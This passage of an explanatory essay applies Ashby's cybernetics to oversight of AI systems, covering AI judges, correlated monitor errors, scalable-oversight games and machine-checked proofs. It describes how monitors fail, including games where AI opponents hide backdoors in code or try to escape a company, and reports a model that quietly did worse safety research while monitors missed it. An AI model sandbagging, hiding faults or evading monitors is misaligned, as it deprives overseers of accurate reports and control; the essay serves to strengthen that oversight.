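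These examples depend on the disturbances repeating, so that one design serves all year, on the machine sensing them directly, and on the person choosing the machine knowing enough to pick the right one. A customer who could not read the catalogue would have only a one in three chance of picking the stabiliser. The mechanics also need breakdowns to be spread out. If a faulty part stopped all 2,000 conditioners at once and each mechanic could repair two a day, the last room would wait fifty working days.

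Ashby thought evolution had arrived at the same method. Genes have too little capacity to specify a response to everything an animal will meet, so in mammals they specify a brain that learns, and the environment supplies much of the detail. Ashby ended by asking whether people could use their present powers to form a regulator "of much more than human capacity" that could deal with the ills of society. He called these last chapters somewhat speculative and did not discuss in them who would set such a regulator's target.

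### When the machine is a trained model

A trained AI model is more like Ashby's learning brain than his thermostat. Developers choose a learning procedure, and the training data determine most of how the model responds. Suppose people help train a model by making 100,000 judgments about which of two answers is better. They supply at most 100,000 bits, while the finished model may take up many billions. Most of the rest comes from data that nobody has read in full.

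This is supplementation on a huge scale. The thermostat's designer decides how it will respond to each temperature, and the water supplies only the temperature. Training data, however, also shape the responses, so they can introduce responses that the developers did not choose and do not know about.

All three conditions behind Ashby's examples become weaker. A model may meet situations unlike those in its training, which researchers call distribution shift. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that applies classical cybernetics to AI agents, describes language models as unreliable components, prone to making things up under distribution shift, drifting away from the goal during long tasks, and failing silently in unusual cases. Silent failure is especially awkward for anyone in the mechanic's position, because nothing alerts them to the fault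 as a hot room does when an air-conditioner breaks.

A model does have an advantage over a thermostat in new situations because it can combine its responses. An agent with five tools that it can use in any order, with repeats, has 125 three-step plans. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that a few tools used flexibly may provide more effective variety than a larger set used rigidly. They also point out that an agent with more possible responses has to do more work to select one. Principia Cybernetica makes the same point about regulators in general. If only one of the 125 plans would work, an agent that chose at random would succeed less than 1% of the time.

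An AI overseer is also less certain to sense a disturbance directly. A thermometer touches the water, but the overseer often reads logs and messages that other AI systems have written. An agent may also receive accurate information about a disturbance and not use it. Wang and colleagues describe "feedback blindness", in which an agent repeats its earlier plan without taking account of the result a tool has just returned.

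Choosing the right machine is harder too. A buyer can check a thermostat with a thermometer in an afternoon, but tests of an AI overseer need to include the failures it will face in use, some of which nobody has thought of. Wang and colleagues recommend that agents treat what they already know as a hypothesis and try small exploratory actions before committing. An agent that is unsure what a database command does could run it on a copy first. This helps with surprises that a small trial can reveal, if the agent recognises that it should be unsure.

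### The good regulator theorem

A regulator that has to deal with new situations seems to need some understanding of the system. Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to have proved something close to this in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They wrote that their theorem changed the status of model-making "from optional to compulsory", for engineers and for the brain.

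Their example of a cow shows why the idea is attractive. A centre in the cow's brain generates more heat when the blood cools. But if icy air blows past the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because the skin senses the cold and the nervous system responds before the blood has cooled. To respond to the cause in this way, the cow needs some connection between cold air and its likely effect, and it is natural to call that connection a model.

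The theorem has three parts: the state of the system, S; the regulator's response, R; and the outcome, Z, which S and R together determine. Each state occurs with a fixed probability. A regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each response in each state, and it is optimal if the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), is as low as possible. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping

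h : S → R

which means that it has one definite response to each state.

The proof assumes, for contradiction, that an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same state in different ways that lead to different outcomes. For example, the state might occur 20% of the time, with the regulator choosing equally often between a response that leads to outcome A and one that leads to B. If A occurs 60% of the time over all states and B 40%, the entropy of the outcomes is 0.97 bits. If the regulator always chose the response that leads to A, the split would be 70% to 30% and the entropy would fall to 0.88 bits, so the regulator was not optimal. Moving probability towards the more common outcome always lowers the entropy. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its responses to a state only if they all lead to the same outcome, in which case it can drop all but one of them without changing the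 outcome.

In Ashby's three-by-three game, the mapping is R's winning strategy, a list with one reply to each of D's moves. In the theorem, "model" means only this list.

### Why the proof shows less than the title

Conant and Ashby conceded that some optimal regulators are not models of their systems, and described these regulators as "unnecessarily complex". A regulator that tosses a coin to choose between two equally good responses would be an example.

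The weak definition of a model is a more serious problem. A regulator that makes the same move whatever the system does still follows a mapping from S to R, so it counts as having a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that a definite rule of response is not meaningful evidence of a model. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that a regulator would also qualify if it copied the state of the system to its output. He thinks the original paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" of any mathematical paper he has seen. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, likewise finds the definition far too permissive, because it covers systems that use no internal model.

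The proof also assumes that the regulator knows the exact state of the system before it responds, which few overseers do. Outcomes can have low entropy and still be bad, as when a water-bath boils every day.

Conant and Ashby also required the probabilities of the states to stay constant, or to change slowly enough to be nearly constant over the period in question. If they change, the best regulator's mapping has to change with them. This matters for AI because a model whose training ended last year keeps last year's mapping unless it can learn in use or somebody retrains it.

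The surviving claim is only that a regulator without needless randomness needs a rule connecting states to responses. This is close to the "requisite knowledge" of Principia Cybernetica, which treats the two principles as equivalent. A regulator can have such a rule without containing anything that could predict what the system will do next.

### When a regulator has to store a model

Wentworth repaired the theorem in two steps. The first allows for imperfect knowledge. The regulator sees some evidence, X, and chooses the response with the highest expected value. If two pieces of evidence imply the same probabilities for the system's state, S, there is no reason to respond to them differently. The simplest optimal regulator therefore behaves as if it had worked out those probabilities, P(S|X), and discarded the evidence. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends this result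 to regulators that minimise entropy. It also stresses that such theorems describe a regulator's behaviour and do not reveal its internal workings. A lookup table could produce the same responses.

Wentworth's second step does reach the inside. The regulator now receives information at two different times. It sees X, stores a summary, M, and later receives Y, which determines the task it faces. It has to respond using only M and Y. Wentworth proved that M must be equivalent to P(S|X), the full set of probabilities, under four conditions:

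1. The regulator makes optimal decisions.
2. Information arrives in at least two parts, and the regulator has to keep the earlier part until it decides.
3. Storage is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as it can without losing performance.
4. The later information can set enough different tasks. For any two different sets of probabilities, there has to be some task in which the best response differs.

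If M treated two different sets of probabilities as the same, the regulator would not be optimal on some task. M would also be storing useless information if it distinguished between two pieces of evidence that led to the same probabilities.

Suppose an AI overseer inspects four software tools each morning and learns for certain which of them are faulty. There are 16 possible results. If the overseer will later only have to decide whether to shut everything down because something is faulty, it can store one bit. If somebody may ask about any one of the four tools, it has to store four bits, because any two of the 16 results require different answers about at least one tool. The overseer thus has to keep a detailed record because its later tasks may vary.

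This is a much better theorem, but it assumes an ideal case. Real AI models make mistakes and store much information they don't need, so the proof does not show that any particular one contains an accurate model of what it regulates.

### Models that an observer attributes

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, took a different approach and proved that an observer can interpret the state of every good regulator as a belief about its environment. They call a regulator good if there is some set of acceptable joint states that the regulator and its environment never leave once they are in it. Suppose that, in such a set for a thermostat, the room is between 19 and 23°C whenever the heater is on, and between 21 and 25°C whenever it is off. The observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is between 19 and 23°C, and this belief will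 change consistently as the thermostat responds to new readings. The proof applies to deterministic systems that change in discrete steps.

Because this result is so general, the model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which keeps a door open and never changes state. One can attribute to it a permanent belief that the door is in an acceptable position, but there is little point in doing so. A detective who rules out suspects one after another, by contrast, has beliefs that change with the evidence. Most regulators lie somewhere between these extremes. Since every regulator has a model in this sense, it is more useful for an overseer of AI to ask which conditions the model distinguishes than whether there is one.

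Control engineers have a stricter result, the internal model principle. For linear systems, a controller can cancel a class of disturbances perfectly and robustly only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them. To cancel a steady 50-hertz hum, for example, it must contain something that oscillates at 50 hertz. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2026) explains that no equally general version exists for nonlinear systems, and proposes a looser connection that does not depend on linearity.

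That paper measures regulation by how far the regulator shortens the simplest description of the outcome. A flat temperature record has a very short description, and a fluctuating one has a longer one. If the regulator saves Δ bits in this way, and knowing the regulator saves M bits in describing the world, then the probability of that pair of world and regulator is at most

C × 2^(M − Δ)

where C is a constant. If Δ is 50 and M is only 10, the factor is about one in a trillion. Good regulation therefore makes it likely that the regulator and the world have structure in common.

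This probability depends on the assumption that short programs are more likely than long ones, but engineers do not pick their designs at random. An off switch turns a noisy machine's complicated output into silence, so Δ may be very large, yet the switch contains almost no information about the machine. Such a simple regulator can work very well if someone knows when to use it.

### Agents with many goals

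"World model" has several meanings in AI research. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive models, video generators and learned simulators among them, and notes that one can view even a rule for choosing actions as implicitly containing a model. Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, use a precise definition, in which a world model gives the probability, to within a known error, of each possible next state after a given action in a given state.

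They proved that anyone can extract such a model from the behaviour of a sufficiently capable agent. The agent must be able to pursue goals made up of as many as n steps, and for each goal its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the true probability of a transition is P, the error in the extracted estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method works by giving the agent choices between incompatible goals. For example, it might have to choose between opening a door in at least seven of ten attempts and opening it in fewer than seven. A capable agent will prefer the first goal only if each attempt succeeds more than about 65% of the time, so its choice is evidence of how likely the door is to open. Many such choices narrow down that probability.

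If a transition happens half the time and an agent is at least 90% as successful as the best possible agent, the error is at most 0.24 when the agent can handle goals of 11 steps and 0.07 when it can handle goals of 101 steps. Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the average error was still low and fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

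This is much stronger evidence of a model than a definite rule of response is. It also suggests that overseers could learn from an agent that knows more about its environment than they do, by extracting its model and using it to check plans. Richens and colleagues leave methods for doing this with large systems to future work.

The theorem's limits matter as much for oversight. An agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action needs no world model, and Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind gives no information about the transition probabilities. The same may be true of a filter that judges one action at a time. Its success is no reason to think it can predict where a series of harmless-looking actions will lead.

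Rare events are another gap. If a transition happens once in 1,000 times, the same agent with goals of 101 steps could misjudge its probability by up to 0.0047, almost five times the true value. A very capable agent can therefore treat a rare disaster as impossible.

The proof also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and that the environment's rules never change. By combining their result with earlier work, Richens and colleagues show that adapting to a new environment takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. So an agent that can handle any request in one company's systems may still fail when the company changes its software.

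In *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025) concentrate on changing and irregular conditions. One of their examples is a sandpile that is quiet most of the time and then collapses in avalanches of very different sizes. A regulator exposed mostly to quiet periods models them well but fails during an avalanche. They suggest training regulators under alternating conditions, so that the regulators learn, unlearn and relearn. The Royal Society published a version of the paper in May 2026, according to JOPRO's *Royal Society Philosophical Transactions A* (2026), an announcement by the authors' research group.

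Alicea and colleagues take the 1970 theorem in its strong form and describe good regulation as a one-to-one match between the states of the regulator and those of the system. They also hold that a regulator with far more states than the system will regulate badly. Neither point follows from Ashby's mathematics, in which several states can share a response and unused responses do no harm. In practice, though, a larger repertoire can make it harder to select a response. Their simulations illustrate how irregular conditions make regulation difficult, but do not test the proposed remedy on a working AI system. They also include an additional internal model that observes the system and supervises the regulator, which amounts to a second layer of regulation.

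### How many layers

*The Law of Requisite Hierarchy* (Aulin-Ahmavaara, 1979), by the Finnish social philosopher Arvid Aulin, extended Ashby's theory of regulation to amplifying regulation and applied it to social hierarchies. According to *Law of Requisite Hierarchy* (Joslyn, 1993), the weaker and more uncertain the available regulators are, the more layers of hierarchy they need to achieve the same result. *Control hierarchy*, an entry in Principia Cybernetica's encyclopedia, explains that one control loop usually leaves some of the variation in place, that a second loop can deal with what remains, and that weaker loops leave more for the next.

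If each layer misses 10% of the problems that reach it, two layers miss 1%. If each misses 30%, it takes four layers to match that. This arithmetic assumes each layer does as well on the problems the previous one missed as on any others, which is often untrue. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, for example, the human testers did much worse on the commands the classifier had missed.

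*Control hierarchy* warns that adding more layers harms regulation overall. One reason is that each layer takes time to pass a problem on, and the error may grow in the meantime.

According to *Self-Steering and Social Hierarchy; the Sociocybernetics of Arvid Aulin*, Aulin also held that a society needs less hierarchy as its production per person rises, and that democracy therefore flourishes as the economy grows. This is an empirical claim, which reasoning about control loops cannot establish.

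### What each layer has to know

The mechanics in Ashby's example need to know which conditioners have failed, what is wrong with them and how to repair them, but not which rooms are cold at any moment. The doctor needs to know about illness but nothing about air-conditioning. Each added layer deals with the failures of the layer below, so it can need a different kind of knowledge and much less of it. Twenty mechanics can manage only because of this, since a minute with a thermometer is enough to check a machine that makes thousands of corrections.

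Some supervision of AI is equally simple. A counter that doesn't understand the task can still detect that an agent has repeated the same action fifty times. But to detect that an agent has drifted from its goal, a supervisor needs the original instructions and enough understanding to compare them with the agent's actions. Wang and colleagues propose that agents monitor their own reasoning for faults of this kind. A monitor that relies on the same model may miss the same faults, so it is safer to keep at least some checks outside the agent.

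Other checks take as much knowledge as the work itself. To recognise that an AI overseer has misjudged a contract, a person may have to read the contract as carefully as the overseer should have done. If the twenty reviewers of the invented fleet need 96 seconds to check each of an AI overseer's verdicts, they can still check only 6,000 a day. They can estimate the overseer's error rate from a sample and replace the overseer if the rate is too high. This regulates the average quality of the verdicts but does not correct most individual mistakes.

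Wentworth's theorem suggests one way to make the upper layers' task easier. A supervisor who decides only whether to leave an AI overseer running needs to know much less about it than one who may have to answer many different questions about it. The drawback is that this supervisor has to switch off the whole overseer to deal with a fault that affects only one kind of case.

Whatever its role, an upper layer also needs some information from outside the layer it supervises, such as a reading from the mechanic's own thermometer or a complaint from someone in a freezing room.

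## How well AI overseers perform

An AI overseer that sees only another system's finished work may do little better than guess at its faults. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested this in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* on AI judges, language models that read another system's output and report what is wrong with it. They treated the judge as a regulator in Ashby's sense and varied what it could see.

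In one example, a user asked an AI assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that it could not answer from them. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the same judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The judge could not have found the mistake from the reply alone, however carefully it read.

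Kumar and colleagues class such a judge as an error-controlled regulator, like Ashby's thermostat. Unlike a thermostat, which can measure the temperature it controls, this judge cannot observe whether the reply is correct.

### What a judge needs to see

The main comparison used 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Kumar and colleagues scored the judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it does not flag. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses or flags everything scores 0.5.

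Three commercial models scored between 0.565 and 0.587 when given only the claims, and between 0.775 and 0.795 when also given the documents. The most expensive model cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but without the documents the three scores differed by only 0.022.

Balanced accuracy gives faulty and sound items equal weight, however rare the faults are. Suppose a judge checked the invented fleet's 200,000 daily actions, flagged 78% of the 200 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 22% of the others. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.78. It would flag about 44,000 actions a day, but the twenty reviewers can read only 6,000, and only one in 283 of the flagged actions would be harmful. A judge that does respectably in a test where half the items are faulty can therefore be of little use where faults are rare.

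Extra information can also make a judge worse. In an experiment with news summaries, a judge that saw only the summary caught 93% of the faulty sentences but also flagged 80% of the correct ones. With the original article, it caught 84% and wrongly flagged 31%. When Kumar and colleagues added a good summary written by a person, the judge wrongly flagged 70%. They suggest that it treated correct sentences as errors when the second summary left out their facts. For questions with a single right answer, showing the judge that answer helped.

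A judge may need only a small part of the source. In another experiment, a judge that saw only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, kept 98% of its ability to find errors but raised slightly more false alarms. This fits Ashby's way of counting disturbances and the part of the good regulator theorem that still holds, because an overseer has to distinguish only the cases that need different verdicts.

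### When a system acts on the judge's reports

Kumar and colleagues also had language models revise their answers in response to a judge's reports. The original instructions contained constraints that a simple program could check, such as a required length, format or keyword. The percentages below are the shares of 1,664 constraints that the program counted as met, so they do not depend on a judge's opinion.

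| Feedback before one revision | Constraints met afterwards |
|---|---|
| Judge that saw only the answer | 70% |
| None, only an instruction to revise | 87% |
| Judge that also saw the constraints | 88% |
| Exact list of failures from the program | 90% |

Before revision, the answers met 84% of the constraints. With feedback from the judge that saw only the answer, the models fixed 90 unmet constraints but broke 331 that they had previously met. Without feedback, they fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge's false complaints led the models to damage good work. In a smaller test, the share of constraints met fell from 85% to 73%, 71% and then 68% over three rounds.

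This judge had an unusually hard task because it did not have the user's request. A more realistic version had the request but not the constraints, as happens when a company puts its rules in instructions that only the answering model receives. Acting on the second judge's reports still lowered the share by eight percentage points.

Kumar and colleagues varied how many constraints the judge saw, using 300 of the answers. Revision lowered the share of constraints met by 12.0 points when the judge saw none of them, raised it by 4.2 points when the judge saw 63%, and raised it by 4.8 points when the judge saw all of them. They present this as a test of requisite variety. But the judge could make the same complaints in every condition, so the experiment mainly varied how much information those complaints carried about the actual faults. In the entropy version of Ashby's law, that amount of information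 limits regulation. The result comes from a single run, and the judge received the partial list in a different form from the full one.

Even full information brought no advantage here over a bare instruction to revise, which improved the same 300 answers by 5.9 points. With a different model as the judge, full information raised scores by 6 to 16 points on all three tasks tested (following instructions, answering questions and arithmetic). Access to the right material prevented most of the harm in both cases, but whether it brought a benefit depended on the judge.

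The researchers also measured how much information a judge's scores carried. A score from 1 to 5 can carry at most 2.32 bits. The judge gave 192 of 298 answers a 5, so its scores carried only 1.56 bits, slightly less than three equally common scores would. Answers revised after such a score improved by 3.6 points, again less than answers revised without feedback. The improvement was 5.9 points with written comments, 1.3 with a list of codes for the broken constraints, and 7.4 with the program's exact list.

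These gains did not correspond to the number of bits. The codes were more specific than a score, but they wrongly marked 60% of the constraints that the answers had met as violated, compared with 52% for the written comments and 1% for the program. Channel capacity limits how much true information a report can contain, but a judge can also use that capacity for false information.

Before running the experiments, Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 predictions. They tested 81, and 32 met the thresholds they had set. Most of the numerical predictions derived from the theory failed. The results are good evidence that judges need the right information, but they give little support for using Ashby's formulas to forecast a judge's score.

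### Noticing a problem in time

A monitor watching a process in progress has to recognise a problem before the outcome is clear. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested this on language model training, where a failed run wastes expensive computing time. The test used 300 runs, 100 of which failed.

Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, estimated the chance that each run would fail. When they saw a recent stretch of data that ended shortly before the failure, they rated a run that would fail as riskier than one that would not about 73% of the time. When they saw only the beginning of the run or its settings, they did so 53% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

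In a stricter test, monitors had to raise the alarm while the run was in progress, with a fixed rate of false alarms. Excluding one method that partly relied on the measure used to define failure, the best monitor was a conventional statistical model, which caught 41% of failures. It often caught them early, and stopping those runs saved an average of 20% of the computing budget per failed run. A company might therefore use such a monitor to save money, but it would need another defence against the 59% of failures that the monitor missed.

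Poor work can be harder to notice than a failed run because nothing visibly breaks. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its monitors had missed most cases in which one of its models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

### Overseeing a stronger system

Monitoring may become harder still when the system is more capable than its overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with four games in which one AI system tries to defeat the oversight of another:

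- In Mafia, five villagers have to work out which of the six players is secretly eliminating the others.
- In Debate, a judge reads an argument between two AI systems and chooses the correct side.
- In Backdoor Code, an overseer looks for a fault that another system has hidden in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping from a company, while a third model decides what happens.

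Engels and colleagues measured ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven. Each model had a general rating, based on which chatbot answers people preferred, and separate ratings as an overseer and as an opponent in each game. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the opponent's general rating were 400 points above the overseer's.

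| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7% is little better than chance, even though it makes debate look much safer than the others. The judge chooses between two sides and would be right half the time by guessing.

The estimates for a 400-point gap are extrapolations, because the strongest model tested, a version of GPT-4o, was only 274 points above the weakest. The models date from early 2025 or before, and today's are far more capable. The games are also simplified. In Backdoor Code, for instance, stronger models did better because more of their hidden faults worked. The working faults were no harder to detect, so part of the apparent decline in oversight came from better programming.

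How quickly performance improves with general ability may be more useful to know than the percentages. In Debate and Wargames, overseers improved as their general ability rose, while their opponents hardly did. In Backdoor Code, opponents improved faster. Whether overseers or the systems they supervise gain an advantage as both become more capable therefore depends on the task, and a designer can look for tasks that favour the overseer.

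### Chaining overseers

A common proposal is to bridge a large capability gap in small steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If this works, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Engels and colleagues analysed this trade-off. Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, skill in the game rises one point for each point of general ability, and the task gives an overseer a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal ability. By their formula, oversight succeeds 9% of the time with one step, 25% with two and 33% with four. A fifth step slightly lowers the success rate, because the gain from smaller gaps no longer makes up for the additional chance to fail.

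If the task gives the overseer no advantage, chaining does not help. Oversight succeeds 1.0% of the time with one step and 0.8% with two. The success rates in the table above already assume the best number of steps for each game, so adding steps would not raise them.

Repeated use adds to the risk. If a developer goes through such a process for every new model and each round has a 99% chance of success, the chance that every round has succeeded drops to one half after 69 rounds. With a new model every two months, this takes eleven and a half years. If each round has a 90% chance of success, it takes just over a year. Engels and colleagues make this calculation for irreversible failures, assuming that the odds stay the same and the rounds are independent.

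### Overseers that make the same mistakes

Using several overseers at once instead of a chain adds little safety if they all miss the same problems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that hundreds of models gave to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. The agreement was strongest among the most accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

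Kim and colleagues found that AI models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. The judges underrated more accurate models, whose correct answers they sometimes rejected. The researchers recommend comparing each judge's verdicts with known correct answers, separately for each model it judges.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures the similarity of two models by how far their mistakes overlap beyond chance. If two models are each right 90% of the time and err independently, both will be wrong on 1% of questions. If they make all their mistakes together, both will be wrong on 10%, so a rate of 5.5% is halfway between the two. The full measure also takes into account whether the models choose the same wrong answer and how much probability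 they give each option.

After adjusting for differences in accuracy, Goel and colleagues found that all nine AI judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. One judge, a large Qwen model, rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Across 130 models, mistakes became more alike as ability rose. The comparison covered models from different developers, so shared ownership does not explain the trend. These are correlations on test questions, and the overlap in mistakes may be larger or smaller when models monitor agents' actions.

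A standard formula converts this overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one item in the whole test. As n grows, the formula's value approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand judges with this correlation would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 in a panel of ten judges, which makes them equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Using different model families, instruction styles or training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors.

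For safety monitoring, the important figure is how often every monitor misses the same problem. If two monitors each miss a share p of harmful actions, they both miss

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With p at 5%, the results for the fleet's 200 daily harmful actions are:

| Correlation between misses | Share both miss | Harmful actions missed per day |
|---|---|---|
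| 0 (independent) | 0.25% | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.20% | 2.4 |
| 0.4 | 2.15% | 4.3 |
| 1 (fully correlated) | 5.00% | 10 |

Partial diversity can be worth having. At a correlation of 0.4, the second monitor still prevents more than half of the remaining harm, but the harm that gets through is more than eight times what an analyst who assumed independence would expect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131.

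A second monitor also adds false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flags 2% of harmless actions, independently of the other, and reviewers read everything that either one flags, they will receive about 8,100 actions a day but can read only 6,000. Independence helps each monitor catch what the other misses, but it also means that they rarely flag the same harmless action, so their false alarms add up. The company could send reviewers only the actions that both monitors flag, but the pair would then miss almost 10% of the harmful ones.

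### Output that a program can check

People can delegate most safely where a simple program can check the result, and mathematical proof is the clearest case. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but once an AI system has written one in a formal language, a small program called a proof checker can verify every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, observes that it doesn't matter if a language model makes things up, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

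In October 2026 the companies Anthropic and Theorem applied this method to software. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs use) and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Such proofs used to take experts years.

The libraries come from a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 small test programs and all inputs under 64 megabytes. They show that each program will finish normally on any of these inputs, without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own internal checks. Testing could not show this, because the possible inputs have a variety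 of about 500 million bits and only a tiny fraction of them could be tried.

Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, reports that Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof. A person reading one line a second throughout every working day would need about 25 years to read them all. A proof checker examines every line instead, so people can concentrate on whether the checker is sound and whether the proved statement is the one they need. This is an excellent example of Ashby's supplementation, because the AI supplies the variety needed to find a proof and the people relying on the proof do not have to trust the AI.

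They do have to read the statement carefully, since a valid proof may prove the wrong statement. When Anthropic used a team of agents to write a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it also ran a program that compared the theorem they had proved with the version in a standard mathematical library. This confirmed that the agents had not proved something easier under the same name. Most software has no such standard statement to compare with.

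The software proofs leave a good deal unproved:

- A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers or send private data to the wrong person.
- The proofs cover the chosen test programs, so a fault may remain in a part of the library that those programs never use.
- They assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. A real computer may behave differently, and a version compiled for another kind of processor would need its own proof.
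- They do not cover larger inputs or later changes to the code.

Using more AI systems does not solve the problem of choosing what to prove. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that a varied group of models can catch faults that violate the specification (the statement of what the software should do) but cannot provide an independent check on the specification itself. If the specification omits privacy, ten excellent checkers can all approve a program that leaks data.

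Much of the fleet's work has no complete specification. A program can verify that an agent sent an email to an approved address or kept a payment under $500, but it can't determine whether the email was tactful or the payment was wise. A company can still divide such tasks, using programs to check the parts with exact rules and AI judges and people to check the rest. In the arithmetic test by Kumar and colleagues, even a correct program could report only that an answer was wrong, not why. The better of the two informed judges identified the mistake, which helped the model more.

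### Checks before relying on an AI overseer

Planted faults are a good first check. If an overseer catches all 59 of 59 planted faults of one kind, the company can be 95% confident that the overseer misses fewer than 5% of faults of that kind. The result doesn't apply to other kinds, so testing all 31 kinds of harm in the fleet to this standard would take about 1,800 planted faults. Some faults should look harmless by themselves and conflict only with a document or a rule, because an overseer that lacks the document will miss them however capable it is. The company should also mix the faults with many ordinary actions to measure false alarms.

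It can then give the same faults to a second monitor of different origin. Different company names are weak evidence that two monitors are independent. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between a model from Google and one from the company Writer, yet found that the two gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Counting the faults that both monitors miss is a better test. If each misses 5% of 1,000 planted faults, independent monitors should have two or three misses in common, while monitors with identical blind spots will miss the same 50. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends repeating such measurements whenever a model changes.

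The second monitor does not have to be a language model. In one of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a small program that checked whether each claim followed from the source found as many errors as a language model and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. It failed on summaries that paraphrased their source, flagging almost everything. A monitor that would perform poorly alone can still be valuable alongside one with different weaknesses.

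Planted faults can test only for problems that somebody has imagined, so people also need to review a random sample of real actions. Suppose the fleet's filter fails to flag ten harmful actions a day, and a second monitor flags 500 of the unflagged actions, including five of those ten. Reviewers with time for 1,800 extra checks a day could read all 500 and spend the other 1,300 checks on actions chosen at random from the rest. They would find five harmful actions a day among the 500 and about one a month in the random sample. That monthly discovery may be the company's only evidence of a harm that both monitors miss, even though the random checks take up most of the reviewers' extra time.

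The random sample's usefulness depends on how well its reviewers spot harmful actions. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, testers rejected fewer than one dangerous command in seven. If the fleet's reviewers did no better, they would find a harmful action in the sample about once every seven months, and the company could wrongly conclude that the monitors were missing almost nothing. The reviewers therefore also need to be tested with planted faults, and they need enough time to read each case properly.

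## Keeping people in charge when AI systems regulate

Handing regulation to a machine can give a person more control over the outcome. Ashby explained why in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, where he separated the regulator, R, from the controller, C, who chooses R's target. In his three-by-three game, R can force any of the three outcomes, so C only has to name one. R then follows the matching list of replies:

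| D's move | Reply if C wants a | Reply if C wants b | Reply if C wants c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | β | α | γ |
| 2 | α | γ | β |
| 3 | γ | β | α |

C does not need to watch D or know the table, because R and the table together form a channel that carries everything from C to the outcome and nothing from D. Ashby concluded that control may depend on achieving regulation first.

One of his exercises gives a numerical example. C wants to transmit 20 bits a second to the outcome, E. The disturbances, D, amount to 5 bits a second, but if R did nothing, E would vary at only 2 bits a second, because the table absorbs the rest. R must therefore receive at least 2 bits a second about D to cancel the variation that would otherwise reach E. It must also receive at least 20 bits a second from C to carry out C's choices.

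For R's own moves, 22 bits a second, the sum of these figures, is enough if R can work with the two minimum rates. Some tables need only 20, because one move can both cancel a disturbance and carry out C's choice. In the three-by-three game, C and D each choose from three options, or 1.58 bits each and 3.17 bits in total, but three replies, or 1.58 bits, are enough for R.

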